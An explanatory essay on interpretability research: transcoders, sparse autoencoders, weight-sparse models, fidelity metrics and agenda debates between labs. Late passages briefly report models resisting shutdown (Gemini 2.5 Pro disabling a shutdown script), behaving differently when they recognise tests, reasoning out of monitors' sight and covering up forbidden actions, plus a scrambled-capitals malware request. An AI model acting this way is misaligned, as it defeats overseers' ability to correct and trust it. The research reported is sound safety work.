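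The team acknowledged that fixing nodes at their averages is a weak test. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other texts and swaps values that are supposed to mean the same thing.

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition proposed another remedy. Ordinary pruning removes every discarded node at once, so it can benefit from removing nodes that would have cancelled each other or the nodes it keeps. Suppose three nodes contribute 5, −5 and 1 to the correct answer, for a total of 1. A circuit with only the first node scores 5, which looks excellent, but the score drops to 0 if a tester puts the second node back.

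The commenter therefore suggests removing random subsets of the discarded nodes, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. A circuit that really performs the computation should pass either test. The adversary needs some restrictions, since it could otherwise break a correct circuit by exploiting noise. In the commenter's own work, it has to choose one subset for a whole batch of texts instead of a new one for each text.

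### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying the weights one by one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a candidate rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model matters on the words "import" and "from".

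To score a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule says it matters, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They then restore the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. For a good rule, recovery is high where the rule applies and low elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the recovery there is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 where it applies and at most 0.25 elsewhere. It also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, which excludes rules such as "always".

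The researchers tested each rule on the text used to write it, then more strictly on ten new samples. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Original text | New samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

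Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison, because both learned from the same stories. The sparse model's lead looks modest on the original text but grows to more than sixfold on new text, where almost all the dense model's rules fail.

The models' ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. When a different language model wrote the rules, the percentages changed by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking stayed the same. The method probably also misses some readable weights, because rules about nearby tokens can't express everything a weight might respond to.

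Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Such a rule can still reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model seems simply to detect numbers, but its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Testing feature-finding methods on known units

A readable network can also help explain ordinary ones indirectly, by showing which interpretability methods work. The Sparse Transformer described earlier, which Korznikov and colleagues released in October 2026, has this purpose. Its weights are dense, but only eight neurons in each MLP can be active on a token. Given descriptions of the Sparse Transformer's neurons, a language model could tell which texts would activate them 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the neurons of a dense model with the same prediction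 loss, it was right 61% of the time.

The team also repeated its comparison of transcoders and SAEs with other settings, three times each. It included a "Matryoshka" version, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. Similarity again refers to the neurons' output vectors:

| Method | Active features | Error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 4 | 2.4% | 0.661 |
| Transcoder | 8 | 0.9% | 0.709 |
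| Transcoder | 16 | 0.7% | 0.720 |
| Matryoshka transcoder | 8 | 3.6% | 0.559 |
| SAE | 4 | 6.8% | 0.378 |
| SAE | 8 | 3.6% | 0.464 |
| SAE | 16 | 2.5% | 0.469 |

Transcoders beat SAEs in every setting, even though this MLP's output has exactly the form that an SAE assumes.

The Matryoshka transcoder and the SAE with eight active features have the same error, but the transcoder's features are much closer to the real neurons. The best scores came from 16 active features, twice the true number, so a researcher who chose the setting with the lowest error would have misjudged the network's sparsity.

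Transcoders were worse at finding a neuron's input pattern than its output pattern. With eight active features, the similarity for input patterns was only 0.564. This matters for attribution graphs because a feature's input pattern determines which earlier features appear to activate it.

The team also used the model to study how mixed neurons might arise. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192, with an error of 7.8%. Each sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense ones, but each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon", a mixture that would look arbitrary to someone who had only the dense layer.

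This is direct evidence that squeezing many readable units into fewer neurons can produce superposition. But the dense layer learned only to copy the sparse one, and the model is very small. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in large language models mainly do one thing, ordinary training must organise those models quite differently from this compressed copy.

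## Could a replacement model be used instead of the original?

Researchers have so far used replacement models to study an original that stays in use. If a replacement were good enough, a company could run it and retire the original, but closely resembling the original wouldn't make it good enough.

The replacement would have to work without error terms, because computing them requires running the original. Without them, Anthropic's best replacement for its 18-layer model agreed with the original on only half of a set of fairly hard prompts.

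A working model has to compute its own attention patterns, and most replacement models do this with the original's attention heads, which are largely unexplained. The OpenMOSS team's replacement for Qwen3-1.7B also covers attention, and according to Neuronpedia, the team calls it a complete replacement model.

People would also need to be able to read the whole system, not just a pruned graph of one answer. A training recipe that gives readable results on one model may not work as well on another. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for two more image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, with the same sparsity penalty. SD3.5's image transcoders had lower errors, but as many as 2,986 features were active per token, compared with at most 584 for FLUX. SD3.5's activations are about ten times smaller, so the same penalty had less effect on them.

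The computation needed to run a replacement model also matters. Sparsity only partly reduces it, because finding the few active features requires computing a reading for all of them. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Llama-3.2-1B described earlier has 1.05 million features that each take 2,048 numbers as input, so this step takes about 2.1 billion multiplications per token, compared with about 0.8 billion for the MLPs that the CLT imitates. The increase is far larger for weight-sparse transformers, at 100 to 1,000 times.

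Finally, companies keep training their models to add skills or correct behaviour. If the extra training changes what the features respond to, the features' labels become wrong, and someone has to check or redo them.

### Can a perfect imitation differ from its original?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that an explanation model, meaning a second model that imitates the first, cannot be completely faithful to the original. She was writing about models that courts, hospitals and banks use. If the imitation computed exactly what the original does, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users may not be able to tell which.

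The weak step in the argument is the claim that a faithful imitation would equal the original, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and one can be easier to read. For example, a network might store its inputs a and b as a + b and a − b, then recover a and b by taking half the sum and half the difference of the stored numbers. A second network that passes a and b straight through gives the same output for every input and is much easier to understand. Parameter decomposition tries to do something similar for real networks.

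Rudin could reply that the original was interpretable all along, since someone has found a readable form of it. But people would still want the readable form, and the rest of her argument supports using it, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary.

Her conclusion does hold for ordinary sparse transcoders, but for a different reason. The number of active features limits how a transcoder can respond to small changes in its input, so it may match the MLP at isolated inputs but not throughout any region around them.

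A replacement model doesn't have to match the original perfectly to be usable, because a disagreement matters only if the replacement's answer is worse. Suppose the replacement picks the same token as the original 98% of the time. If the mismatches are independent, it has about a 13% chance of writing the same 100-token passage (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), but many of the passages that differ may be just as good.

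Errors in the mechanism also have different consequences when the replacement is used instead of the original. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated it with a linear model that used race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If she is right, the linear model describes COMPAS incorrectly. But if a court used the linear model, race would directly affect the predictions.

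Rudin advises building an interpretable model from the start. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but she reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate. She makes this case mainly for structured data with meaningful variables. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for writing text, so an interpretable language model may have to perform somewhat worse.

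### Measuring lost performance in training compute

It is hard to judge how serious a small rise in prediction loss is. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) suggested asking how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss.

To find out, researchers train ordinary models with different amounts of compute and fit a curve to their losses. A simple version is

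L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants. Solving for compute gives

equivalent share of compute = (L_original / L_surrogate)^(1/b)

The result depends heavily on b. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, measured it as about 0.06 for a family of ordinary language models. With that value, small rises in loss correspond to a lot of compute:

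| Rise in loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 3% | 61% |
| 15% | 10% |

These percentages are only illustrative, since b differs between model families and real curves flatten out as the loss approaches its minimum.

This is the source of the 10% figure for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), mentioned near the start. Gao and colleagues had inserted the SAE about five sixths of the way through the network. An older score made the same SAE look almost perfect, at 98.2%. It compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

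score = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a poor SAE scores well by comparison. If the loss were 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 with the SAE and 12 with zeros, the SAE would score 9.7/10, or 97%. On the illustrative curve, a model trained with only 10% of the original's compute would also have a loss of 2.3.

The 10% figure is now mainly of historical interest. It was measured for one SAE at one point in a model from 2023, so we can infer little from it about a current replacement model with a transcoder for every MLP. Later papers usually report loss, KL divergence or agreement instead, and newer compute-equivalent figures are hard to find.

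### Changing the original until it is readable

Researchers can adapt the original model to the surrogate instead of improving the surrogate. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted a trained SAE into a language model and froze the weights of both. They then added a correction AB to each of the model's weight matrices W, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. They trained only A and B, to bring the predictions of the model with the SAE closer to those of the original.

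On the Gemma 2 models, this closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in loss and needed only 15 million tokens of text. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from many subjects, also improved with the SAE in place:

| Model | Original | Original with SAE | Adapted, with SAE | Adapted, without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 68.8 |
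| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The model now works better when it has to rely on the SAE's features, but the features are no easier to read. The SAE was unchanged, and an automated readability score stayed at about 0.83. For the Gemma models in the loss tests, the corrections came only after the SAE, so they couldn't restore information that the SAE had dropped. The later layers presumably came to depend less on that information.

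Adaptation helped most when several SAEs were in place. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 nats to 2.78. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable to someone who wants to study the original. That objection doesn't apply to a company that plans to run the changed model.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* applies a similar idea to attention. It adds a gate to every connection between two tokens in an attention head:

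new attention weight = gate × old attention weight

Each gate is either 0 or 1. Further training opens as few gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss close to a chosen target. Training gives more weight to prediction when the loss is too high and closes more gates when the loss is low enough.

For GPT-2, the target loss was 3.50, compared with the original 3.48, and only 0.22% of the connections stayed open. On the 64-token texts in the experiment, that is fewer than ten connections per head. For OLMo-7B, the target loss was 2.29, compared with the original 2.25, and 0.44% stayed open. The paper describes this as keeping the original performance, but on the illustrative curve above, OLMo's rise in loss would be equivalent to losing about a quarter of its training compute.

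The circuits became much smaller. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the correct letter in a copying task took 9 attention heads instead of 61. Across the tasks, circuits had between 5 and 97 times fewer connections. The team also trained CLTs on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2. In the attribution graphs, the average edge between features ran through 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version, and tracing these routes took minutes instead of hours.

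The MLPs still need transcoders or some other explanation. The new circuits overlapped the old ones by only about half, so they are better evidence about the changed GPT-2 than about the original.

Shabalin and Piotrowski changed the MLPs instead, and kept their neurons. They split each neuron into two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, and kept only the strongest features on each token, typically about 50. Without correction, the resulting model was poor. They then trained one matrix M to correct the output of each MLP:

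ŷ = M(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …) = a₁(Mw₁) + a₂(Mw₂) + …

Here aᵢ is the activation of a remaining neuron and wᵢ is its output vector. As the second form shows, each neuron still writes a single fixed vector, so the correction doesn't have to add an unreadable step.

The corrected models matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, with a lower KL divergence, but reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Transcoders therefore seem to use some of their features to represent details that hardly affect the model's predictions and that a working replacement can do without. The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but the neurons' weaker activations were harder to interpret, and neurons were much worse at representing specific two-word phrases.

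### A language model sold as interpretable

Replacement models remain research tools, but in 2026 the company Guide Labs began offering a language model it had designed to be interpretable. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model and its public weights in February. In June, Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) announced a platform that runs a version trained to follow instructions, available by invitation as a research preview.

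Steerling isn't a surrogate, because Guide Labs trained it from scratch. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. Just before choosing a token, it splits its final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

The first part, k, combines vectors for about 33,000 labelled concepts, such as topics and tones. To train these, Guide Labs used an automated system to label more than a trillion tokens of text. The second part, u, comes from about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and the third, e, is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so every token's logit is an exact sum of contributions from the three parts.

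If the concepts contributed 3 and 1 and the remainder e contributed 0.5, the concepts would account for 4/4.5, or 89%, of the total. Steerling's average was 88% before instruction training. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it isn't the share of the output that comes from concepts people can name. Madsen and colleagues also tested a smaller model without e. All of its output came from concepts, but it performed so much worse that they kept e in Steerling.

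A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, points out that only the final vector passes through the readable layer. It also warns that training concepts to match their labels could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this concern, because the concepts do affect the logits. But it doesn't show how the earlier layers activated a concept, or whether that concept carries information its label leaves out. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

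The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without it. They describe the drop in performance as small and constant across scales. However, the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest models, which distorts the comparison, and they extrapolated the drop at 8 billion parameters. Steerling's final loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 forecast from the small models with the layer.

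Comparisons with other models are harder to interpret. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 times | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 times | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 times | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 times | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 times | 60.4 |
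| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 times | 60.0 |

Steerling is not ahead of LLaDA, the other diffusion model in the table, though Guide Labs says it is ahead of models with comparable compute. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks and LLaDA averaged 54.7. Interpretability may not be the reason, since Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling's weaknesses to too little mathematics and code in its training data and to masking too much of the text late in training.

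Steerling's instruction training also tests whether readability survives further training. Guide Labs kept most of its interpretability objectives during this stage. The concepts' share of the output rose slightly, from 87.6% to 89.3%, and the labels matched their concepts a little better. But the measured overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts almost doubled, from 1.55 to 2.86, which makes it harder to attribute an output to one group rather than the other. Training without those objectives might harm readability more.

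### Inherited faults

A close copy of a language model would keep its abilities, but also its biases, false beliefs and any harmful behaviour, so high fidelity can be a disadvantage if the goal is a safer system. A replacement that leaves the original's attention heads unchanged also keeps any faults in them, and people still can't read that part of the network.

But a less accurate copy isn't necessarily safer, because nobody chooses which behaviour it loses. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the malware request in scrambled capitals, but in the graph for that prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found mostly error nodes on the scrambled words. A replacement without error terms might have failed to recognise the request and complied. A replacement might also lose or keep harmful behaviour that the original shows only on rare prompts, and either outcome could go unnoticed because it wouldn't change the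 average error much.

The best argument for using a close copy is that people can find its faults and deliberately remove them. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes this process for Steerling. An auditor identifies the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, then suppresses those concepts while the model runs.

Being able to read a concept doesn't guarantee control over it. When Madsen and colleagues tried to strengthen concepts in Steerling after its initial training, about a third never became active, however strong the change. They had to train the model specifically to respond to these changes. The average score for combining the intended concept with fluent text then rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. These tests strengthened concepts, so they don't show how reliably suppression removes harmful ones.

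A successful repair would also look like a loss of fidelity. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer to a prompt 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and the repaired copy does the reverse. The KL divergence between them is 1.76 nats, the same as if the original were safe 90% of the time and the copy harmful 90% of the time. A team that wants to improve on the original therefore has to decide which behaviour to keep and test the rest separately.

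## When does a gain in fidelity count, and for which programme?

When a replacement model matches the original more closely, people may learn more about the original, get a better working system, or gain nothing useful. They can't tell these outcomes apart from a fidelity score, so reverse-engineering and interpretable-by-design work each need their own test.

### A test for each programme

No surrogate comes close to the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, who want to predict a network's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, but it suggests how to recognise progress. The surrogate should predict the original better than before, both on unfamiliar inputs and when someone changes the original's activations. One possible score for the interventions is

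score = 1 − Σ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² / Σ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the actual change in the original's logits and Δ̂ is the change the surrogate predicts. Perfect predictions score 1, and a surrogate that always predicts no change scores 0. Suppose an intervention lowers two words' logits by 4 and 2. If the surrogate predicts drops of 3 and 2, it scores 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. If it predicts a drop of 4 for one word but a rise of 2 for the other, it scores only 0.2.

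To compare two surrogates fairly, researchers have to use the same interventions for both, for example by copying activations from the original model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If they define the interventions using each surrogate's own features, they test the two surrogates on different interventions.

A high fidelity score isn't enough, since an exact copy of the original network would get one. People must also be able to follow how the surrogate reaches its predictions. A low score can mislead too, because networks often compensate when a researcher removes one of their parts. A surrogate might therefore describe the normal mechanism correctly but overestimate the effect of removing part of it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) lists this compensation, called "self-repair", among the obstacles to full reverse-engineering.

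A surrogate passes the design test if, running alone, it is more capable than the previous version at equal readability and cost. The original model isn't part of the test. Leo Gao and colleagues compare their weight-sparse transformers in roughly this way, by plotting prediction loss against circuit size, and the best available combinations form a frontier. Making the weights sparser moves a model along this frontier, since its circuits shrink but its predictions get worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves the frontier. The team treats circuit size as only a proxy for readability, and its plot leaves out the enormous cost of compute, which a company would have to include.

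### Four invented surrogates

Suppose a team tries four ways of improving a replacement model. The numbers are invented. The original model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, and every version of the replacement model runs without error terms and uses the same amount of compute. The last column shows how often a person can tell from a feature's label which of two texts activates the feature, where guessing would give 50%.

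| Version | Agreement with original | Intervention score | Correct answers | Label test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 0.3 | 50% | 80% |
| Closer copy | 90% | 0.3 | 66% | 80% |
| Better map | 50% | 0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| Stronger performer | 75% | 0.1 | 80% | 80% |
| Unreadable match | 90% | 0.6 | 66% | 52% |

The closer copy is progress only for design. It answers more questions correctly and is just as easy to read, but it is no better at predicting the effects of editing the original. It may have learned the original's answers without learning its steps, like the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that turned an XOR circuit into a lookup table. Even for design, it counts as progress because more of its answers are correct, not because it matches the original more closely. On a subject where the original is usually wrong, a closer copy would be a worse system.

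A surrogate that predicts the effects of interventions better but still gets half the outputs wrong is progress only for reverse-engineering. It can predict interventions well despite those errors because the prediction depends on how much the original's preferences change, and the surrogate can match that change from a different starting point. Suppose the original prefers "Austin" to "Sacramento" by 5 points, and an intervention cuts this to 1. The surrogate starts at 2 and falls to −1.5. It now picks the wrong city, but its predicted change of −3.5 is close to the true change of −4. Researchers who study the original can also correct the starting point with error terms, which a company running the surrogate alone can't do.

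Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. If so, a surrogate that captured only the legible structure could explain the largest effects and still often give the wrong answer.

The stronger performer beats the original by working differently, which is a clear gain for design. It answers 80% of the questions correctly and the original answers 70%, so they must disagree on at least 10%. Requiring perfect agreement would therefore rule out any improvement. For reverse-engineering, this version is a loss, because its intervention score falls to 0.1. Its mechanisms may be worth studying, but nobody should report them as the original's.

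The unreadable match helps neither programme, although it has the best pair of matching scores in the table. People can't tell from its features why it makes a prediction, so using it only replaces one opaque network with another. They might use it to search for promising experiments, but they would still have to explain the results some other way.

Some sceptics expect every faithful surrogate to end up like this. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts describes their view that faithful explanations grow more complex as the system does, until they are useless. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. His reply is a good reason to expect experiments on networks to be easy, but a weaker one to expect short explanations.

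None of the four versions counts for both programmes. A surrogate would count for both only if it predicted interventions better and answered more questions correctly while staying just as readable.

### Which programme do real gains help?

The argument for crediting design alone is that researchers improving surrogates are gradually building a new network and mistaking it for a description of the old one. Larger CLTs for Anthropic's 18-layer model reconstructed the MLPs' outputs more accurately but were slightly worse at predicting the direction in which a change spreads. Leo Gao and colleagues warn that circuits found this way may reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions as well as the model's true mechanisms. But the new network isn't yet a good product either, because it usually uses the original's attention heads and makes many mistakes without error terms.

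For that reason, others would count a gain in fidelity only for reverse-engineering. A surrogate's performance alone hardly matters if nobody is going to run it in place of the original, and researchers can check whatever it suggests on the original. The CLT for Haiku had large errors but still led to the discovery that Haiku plans rhymes. Nanda and colleagues add that, despite some progress on inherently interpretable models, they see no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. But if a rough surrogate is good enough to suggest hypotheses, it isn't clear how much a more accurate one would add.

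The case for joint progress is that both programmes need tools to train sparse networks, run them efficiently and label their parts. For example, in the bridges between dense and weight-sparse models, each encoder keeps only the activations with the largest absolute values. Leo Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose features are the sparse model's own activations. Better SAE training could therefore help people build the readable model and connect it to the dense one.

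Some organisations treat understanding and design as one project. According to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), Goodfire wants to make AI something people can understand, debug and deliberately design, like ordinary software. The company reports using interpretability to find a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease in another company's model, and retraining models by targeting specific internal components. These examples, which come from a funding announcement, show that one company can do both kinds of work, but they don't show that a more faithful surrogate improves both.

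Programmes that share tools also don't necessarily share results. A faster training method makes all four invented surrogates easier to produce, including the unreadable one. Better automatic labels help people read surrogates and designed networks, but they also help people read the original model's neurons directly, which makes surrogates less necessary.

The most pessimistic answer is that more faithful surrogates help neither programme, because the useful results come from simpler methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, and blame a flawed basic assumption. The planning results for Haiku and Qwen3 are hard to reconcile with such a broad claim. A narrower version is more convincing, and it comes from researchers who had spent about half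 a year improving fidelity scores.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, where Nanda and colleagues work, devoted much of 2024 to SAEs. For the first half of the year, the team mostly tried to preserve more of a model's performance at a given sparsity. They succeeded, but didn't know what a lower error meant if it wasn't zero, or how low it had to be before SAEs became useful.

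They learned much more when they tested SAEs on specific tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In a talk the day after the essay appeared, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that SAEs were good for coming up with explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, SAEs worked less well than simpler tools, such as linear classifiers trained on the model's activations.

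One of the team's main examples is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared never to misbehave in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this vector while the model ran. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did no better than the single vector, despite the work that had gone into them.

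In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of very advanced AI, find a measurable task on today's models that tracks it, and try the simplest methods first. They would judge reverse-engineering by its results on such tasks, "not approximation error".

Several of their reasons concern surrogates directly. Dictionary methods leave substantial errors that show no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs also learn concepts that were in the smaller ones' errors, so those errors weren't just noise. The team found similar strengths and weaknesses in transcoders, and thinks its lessons probably apply to them too.

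Other reasons would apply even to a perfect surrogate. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values results that would matter if very advanced AI arrives in two to five years. Models now behave in ways that researchers could previously only speculate about, so there are more urgent cases to investigate. Most existing methods also work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on agents that act over many steps. This last problem is partly a limitation of surrogates, because an attribution graph explains one token at a time.

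The pivot was only partial. The same essay recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that month.

A commenter on the essay objected to choosing research by its expected impact. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. The commenter's argument supports curiosity about networks in general, but not further work on reconstruction error.

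### Leo Gao's defence of full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao (2025) replied in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* that the ambitious programme was far from dead. This was his personal opinion, not OpenAI's. He compared simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which can leave a programmer with a misleading picture. With a proper debugger, the programmer may see how many assumptions were wrong. He also expected future AI to differ greatly from current models, so he wanted to know why a safety method works, not just that it works today.

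Gao agrees that researchers need measurable goals, but thinks the ambitious programme already has them. Two of his tests are stricter than the fidelity scores described earlier. In one, researchers replace a feature's activations with ones simulated from its written explanation, as Goodfire's researchers did for neurons. The other is causal scrubbing, the swapping test that his own team's weight-sparse circuits don't fully pass. Both tests substitute the explanation for part of the network and check whether the model still performs as well, so a surrogate can't pass just by having accurate outputs. According to Gao, every current method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised. Researchers therefore use weaker ones, and have little incentive to adopt a stricter test on which their next result would look no better than the last.

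As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for tasks of roughly similar complexity. The first, published in 2022, contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The second, from a weight-sparse model, needs about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the 2022 circuit came from an existing model, while Gao's team trained a new model to be readable. He acknowledges this and guesses that his team can extend its techniques to existing models. Until it does, the comparison shows a large gain for design but only a possible one for reverse-engineering.

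Gao describes Anthropic's circuit tracing as another ambitious approach, which gives up some rigour to work on much larger models. His own plan starts with small ones. He thinks studying a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. This is the best argument for joint progress, because each interpretable model would also help researchers understand how networks work. The argument depends on small and large models sharing enough structure for the lessons to carry over.

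A commenter on his post questioned the goal, arguing that nobody could answer every question about a large AI system because no person could hold all its detail. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious instead of pragmatic. The two camps are close on how to test an explanation. Nanda and colleagues count a correct prediction about an intervention as a good task, and Gao's preferred tests are also interventions. The camps disagree more about whether complete understanding is a sensible target.

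### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed CLTs and attribution graphs, has since changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models are thinking at different levels of abstraction.

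One of his reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, including attacks by AI systems on people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

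These reasons are about urgency and would apply just as strongly if CLTs had no errors, so Anthropic's shift shouldn't be taken as a judgement on surrogates. They also weaken part of the case for relying on simple methods. When Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they just read its written reasoning. The reasoning seemed unclear about which instruction took priority, and once they clarified this in the prompt, the model always complied. That approach works only while models write down the reasoning that matters. If they stop, researchers will need better ways to read activations, though these may be simple classifiers rather than surrogates.

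### What should change where effort goes?

Small shifts would matter because only the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse-engineering, according to an estimate in Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*. The review lists Leo Gao among them, although his best-known circuits come from models he helped design.

A large drop in the compute that readable models need would be the best reason to move people towards design. If weight-sparse models needed only two or three times the compute of comparable dense ones, instead of at least 100 times, some companies might use them for high-stakes work, and readable models could improve without imitating other models.

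Effort should move towards reverse-engineering if surrogates begin to predict the effects of new interventions well, especially effects that pass through several of the original model's own MLPs. It would also be a good sign if small readable models repeatedly led to correct predictions about ordinary ones, as they did with the bracket-counting weakness. If most circuits in a weight-sparse model led to similar discoveries, Leo Gao's approach of using small models would look much more promising.

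A result can also count against surrogates without favouring design. If the original model's neurons are just as good for predicting the effects of interventions, researchers can stop training surrogates but continue reverse-engineering. If a prompt or a linear classifier does a safety task just as well, that task isn't a reason to fund either programme.

A high fidelity score shouldn't shift research effort if error terms guarantee it or predictable prompts make it easy to get. The same goes for a lower reconstruction error that requires many more active features, and for a replacement score that rises only because the graph's paths got shorter. Even a real improvement, measured without error terms on hard prompts, is evidence only for the design programme until someone also tests interventions.

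Low scores can be more informative than high ones. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, one participant argued that the field was far from full reverse-engineering because it couldn't explain a large share of model performance. That inference still holds, because a surrogate can't fully explain behaviour that it fails to reproduce. When errors supply most of the input to an answer, as they did for Haiku's refusal of the scrambled malware request, researchers should make no claim about how the original model reached it, even if the remaining features are readable.
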